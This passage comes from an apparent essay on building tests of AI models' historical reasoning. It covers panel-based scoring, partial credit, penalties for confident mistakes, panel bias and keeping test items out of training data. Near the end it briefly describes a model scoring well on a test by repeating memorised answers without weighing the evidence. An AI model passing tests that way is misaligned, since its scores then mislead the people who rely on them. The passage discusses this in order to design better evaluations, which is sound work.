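Scoring the assistant against each historian and averaging the results shows how much the historians disagree. An answer of 50% then scores 0.16 instead of 0, and an answer of 10% scores 0.32. No assistant could score lower than 0.16, so that figure measures the panel's disagreement, not the assistant's mistakes. For claims like this, the tester should put more weight on whether the answer describes both positions and the reasons for them.

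*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to mark such answers. It tests whether models can represent the past by comparing an answer with several acceptable ones and with tempting wrong ones, which allows partial credit. Each historian on a panel could write a short answer about Hinrik and Tideke. A judge would then decide whether the assistant's answer was as good as theirs, and better than an overstated answer and an erasing one supplied by the designer.

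A confident answer deserves a larger penalty when experts are unsure. *GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark, similarly penalises models more for confident mistakes on questions that people still find hard, because people are less likely to notice those mistakes.

The choice of panel can determine the test's result. Five historians trained in American universities might all accept the translation "being lustful with each other" in Walatta Petros's biography, while a panel that included scholars from Ethiopian church schools would probably be divided. The test's designer should publish each panel member's name and answers so that critics can recalculate the scores without the members they distrust.

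### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Once a test is public, developers may train the next model on text that includes its questions. The model may then repeat a memorised answer, such as that Dahl's file is worth 70%, without evaluating the evidence. PhantomBench reduces this problem because Jung and Gonen's software can generate new names on demand.

For each new set of historical files, the designer would have to change the evidence as well as the names. If every file with a court record and a letter had a panel probability of 70%, a model could learn that pattern and ignore what is in the documents. Each new set would therefore take a lot of work, because the designer would have to alter the evidence, by making the witness an enemy or removing the letter, and then ask the panel again.

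Test questions about real people are harder to keep out of training data. Models have been trained on plenty of text about Elagabalus, so a good answer may be copied from one well-argued web page. Documents that nobody has put online make better tests. Jordan Sand's test with the Japanese schoolgirl's diary worked because the chatbots had nothing to copy, though his published account has now made it less useful. Archives hold many more unpublished letters, and an archivist could lend a few for testing before releasing them.

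The designer could publish half of the files and keep the other half secret. Developers could use the public half to find faults in their models. If a model then did much better on the public files than on equally difficult secret ones, it would probably have learned the answers instead of the skill.
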